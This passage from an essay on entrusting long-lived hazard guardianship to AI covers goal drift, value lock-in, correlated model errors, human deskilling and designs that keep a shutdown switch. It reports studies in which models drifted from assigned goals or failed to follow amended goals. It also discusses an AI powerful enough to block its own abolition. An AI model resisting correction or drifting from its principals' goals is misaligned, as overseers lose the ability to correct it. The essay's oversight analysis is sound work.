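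The other assumption is that no stronger rival intervenes, but a waste agency would not be the most powerful institution in the world. It would depend on other organizations to make its AI's chips and on somebody to pay for the electricity, and a legislature could abolish it. If such agencies ended at the same rate as postwar US agencies, one would have an even chance of lasting 18 years, however faithful its AI was. An AI powerful enough to prevent its own abolition would last longer, but nobody could correct it.

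Some early evidence on whether AI keeps to its goals comes from *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), which had AI models manage a simulated stock portfolio. Their instructions were to maximize profit, while news and messages pushed them to favor companies with low emissions. All the models except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, kept to the goal for 30 rounds. But when the newer models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Some could identify the right goal but failed to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift consistently across the experiments.

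These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. A few dozen rounds of trading are also weak evidence about a century of guarding waste. The results give some support to frequent resets, since the newer models did well when they started fresh. But a fresh copy has to learn what has happened since the last reset, and it may have to rely on records that a drifting system wrote.

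It's also hard to say what counts as drift. A guard might change its methods because the groundwater has shifted, as it should, or because it has lost sight of its purpose. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers still have no accepted criterion for telling the two apart. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving the original AI a summary of what a later version wants to do, and treating the change as drift if the original is confident that it breaks a rule the original never wanted broken. That would probably catch an obvious betrayal, but the original might also reject a sensible change because it hadn't learned the facts behind it.

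### Preserving mistakes and tyranny

The same methods would work for terrible goals. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to imitate him closely, then filling the government, police and army with copies of it. Dictatorships can change when the leader dies or his supporters turn against him, and neither would happen in this scenario.

Well-meaning founders could also do lasting harm. An AI that strictly applied the old rule at the Trial of the Pyx would have kept passing light coins forever. One that understood the purpose of the trial might have pointed out the mistake, but understanding a purpose doesn't help if the purpose is wrong. An AI that faithfully served the lawmakers of 1700, for example, would have protected slavery. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend partly on new generations replacing old ones, which a permanent AI would prevent. An institution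 afraid of drift might also suppress arguments that could change its goals. According to Finnveden and colleagues, this could keep it stable even if its values would prove incoherent on reflection.

One answer is to entrench only a narrow task, such as preventing the use of weapons of mass destruction, and leave everything else open to change. Finnveden and colleagues also suggest that an institution could allow change only from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes.

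Even a narrow task can require broad power. An AI could guard a repository with some sensors and a way to call the police, but it might need to watch many laboratories and homes to stop anyone in the world from building a dangerous weapon.

Power can also grow. MacAskill describes a government that is secure for ten years and uses them to make itself secure for another 20, then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", and warns that a few minimal moral rules could develop into a much broader lock-in. Suppose the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period and halves that risk in each later one. Its chance of never losing power is

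(1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.05)(1 − 0.025)… ≈ 81%

If the risk stayed at 10% in each period, the government would have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, and it would eventually fall. The founders of a safety body might welcome greater durability, but they should be wary of an AI guard that gains new powers at every renewal.

The AI's authority could expire every 20 years unless people renewed it, while the duty to guard the hazard continued. This would offer some protection, but if the AI supplied all the information about the hazard, voters would have little basis for refusing renewal. They would need advice from people who could examine the site themselves.

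### Copies that fail together

Keeping several copies of an AI protects well against random damage but poorly against faults the copies share. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in any year, the copies decide by majority vote, and engineers replace faulty copies at the end of each year. The table shows the chance that most copies are faulty in at least one year out of 300.

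| Number of copies | All faults independent | One fault in ten affects every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 9% | 31% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 9 | under 0.001% | 26% |

Five copies are very safe if their faults are independent, but if one fault in ten hits every copy, adding more than five barely helps. Identical copies of an AI would share any flaw from their training, so if one misread a certain kind of leak, the others would too.

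Buying AI from different companies may help less than designers hope, because the models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

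Mistakes in the answer keys may explain some of these shared errors, because two good models would agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. Shared errors still matter when one AI checks another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

An AI overseer therefore needs a different kind of check alongside it. A float switch, for example, can detect rising water without any AI. People can also help if they look for themselves. If the AI misses 5% of faults and an inspector working independently misses 20%, together they miss only 1%. But if the inspector looks only where the AI points, the inspector catches none of the faults the AI missed, and together they still miss at least 5%. So inspectors should record their findings before they see the AI's.

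### Whether people lose the skill to check

Inspectors who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). Four Polish centers introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's colon. After that, they used the AI on some days and not on others.

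The researchers compared 795 examinations from roughly the three months before the change with 648 unaided ones from the three months after it, all by the same 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and differences in patients' age and sex did not explain it. Fortune (2025) reported that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, was surprised by the result and suspected that the doctors had come to rely too much on AI.

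However, this was an observational study, and AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, so the centers took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before AI was introduced. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors searched less carefully. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against blaming AI alone. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

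A newer trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before the period and 27.2% after, a difference that could easily be chance. Less experienced doctors found growths more often while using AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, their rate afterward was about the same as at the start.

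The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the time of the final tests, while the Polish ones were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The trial left out growths under 5 millimeters, so it could have missed a decline in doctors' ability to find small ones. It was also too small to rule out a serious loss, because its result for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%.

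AI may even help people learn. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who first trained with AI later scored better on quality measures, but they studied only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

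None of this shows what happens to people who never work unaided. The Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI. A guard who had spent 20 years only supervising an AI would have had no such practice, and might have to relearn the job as the Fogbank team did.

### A model of lost capacity

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) models how a loss of skill could spread through government. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slower dangers. In the model, AI systems that select information to attract attention worsen this tendency. Governments move money and experts from prevention to emergencies and let AI make more decisions because it is faster. Officials then get less practice and become less able to question the AI, so governments hand over still more decisions.

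The main equation is

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ(1 − *δD*ₜ − *αU*ₜ)

where *C* is people's capacity to question and change the AI's decisions, and *D* is the share of decisions that AI makes. *U* is 1 in a year when people's skills go unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets *δ* at 8% and *α* at 9%. If AI makes every decision and people's skills go unused, capacity falls by 17% a year and halves in less than four years. Over a simulated 40 years, prevention bodies pass a point of no return after 15 to 20. With other assumed rates, this takes anywhere from 8 to 50 years.

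These curves follow from assumed equations, not data on governments that handed decisions to AI. Sahoo based the rates on studies of outsourcing and fading skills, which may not apply. More importantly, the equation has no term for rebuilding capacity, so capacity can never rise, and it's unsurprising that Sahoo found a point of no return at every rate tested. If hiring and training restored 10% of the original capacity each year, capacity would settle at 10/17, or 59%, of its starting level instead of falling toward zero.

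Sahoo also cites US federal spending on prevention, which by the paper's own classification fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, adjusted for inflation. AI did not make those budget decisions, so the figures show at most that prevention funding did not recover after the financial crisis. They also look unreliable, because the paper says prevention made up about 86% of federal spending in 2007. The government spent around $2.7 trillion that year, and 86% of that is about $2.3 trillion.

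The feedback is still plausible, and Sahoo's main remedies, protecting the budgets of prevention bodies and reserving some important decisions for people, are sensible. Sahoo also suggests tracking how often people challenge the AI's recommendations. A decline could mean that the AI had improved or that people had stopped checking. Planting a few wrong recommendations would help show whether people were still checking.

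### What to give machines and who can switch them off

A designer can use AI for constant monitoring without giving it control of the institution. The table shows one way to divide the work at a waste site.

| Task | What the AI does | What people keep doing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading sensors | Checks all of them continuously | Check a random sample before seeing the AI's findings |
| Diagnosing faults | Suggests causes and repairs | Diagnose some faults unaided, including planted ones |
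| Responding to emergencies | Takes quick, reversible steps, such as starting a pump | Practice those steps, and decide on irreversible ones, such as sealing a shaft |
| Applying the rules | Points out rules that no longer serve their purpose | Decide whether to change them |
| Replacing the AI | Runs alongside its successor for comparison | Choose the tests and approve the successor |

Switching the AI off should be easier than changing its goals. If staff are well trained, an unnecessary shutdown creates some extra work, whereas a bad change to the goals could go unnoticed for years. The outside overseer and representatives of people near the site should each be able to suspend the AI for, say, 30 days while staff take over. The managers it watches should not be able to suspend it on their own, because they might do so to avoid an embarrassing finding. Changing the AI's basic duty should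 require the same votes and consent as changing the duty in law.

An amendment must also change what the AI does. Menon and colleagues gave models a profit goal for 15 rounds, then changed the goal in their instructions to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The researchers could not tell whether these two had missed the change or were ignoring it. They also warn that an AI that holds firmly to its goals may be harder to correct. After any amendment, the operators should restart the AI without its old working history and have outsiders test whether it follows the new goal.

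Once a year, staff should switch the AI off and run the site themselves for a day while outside testers plant faults. Where danger could develop within minutes, they could do this for one part of the site at a time and leave the simple alarms on. The exercise would test whether the off switch works and whether staff can manage without the AI. If they can't manage for a day, the institution needs to train or hire people until they can, because otherwise staff will be afraid to switch the AI off when it is wrong.
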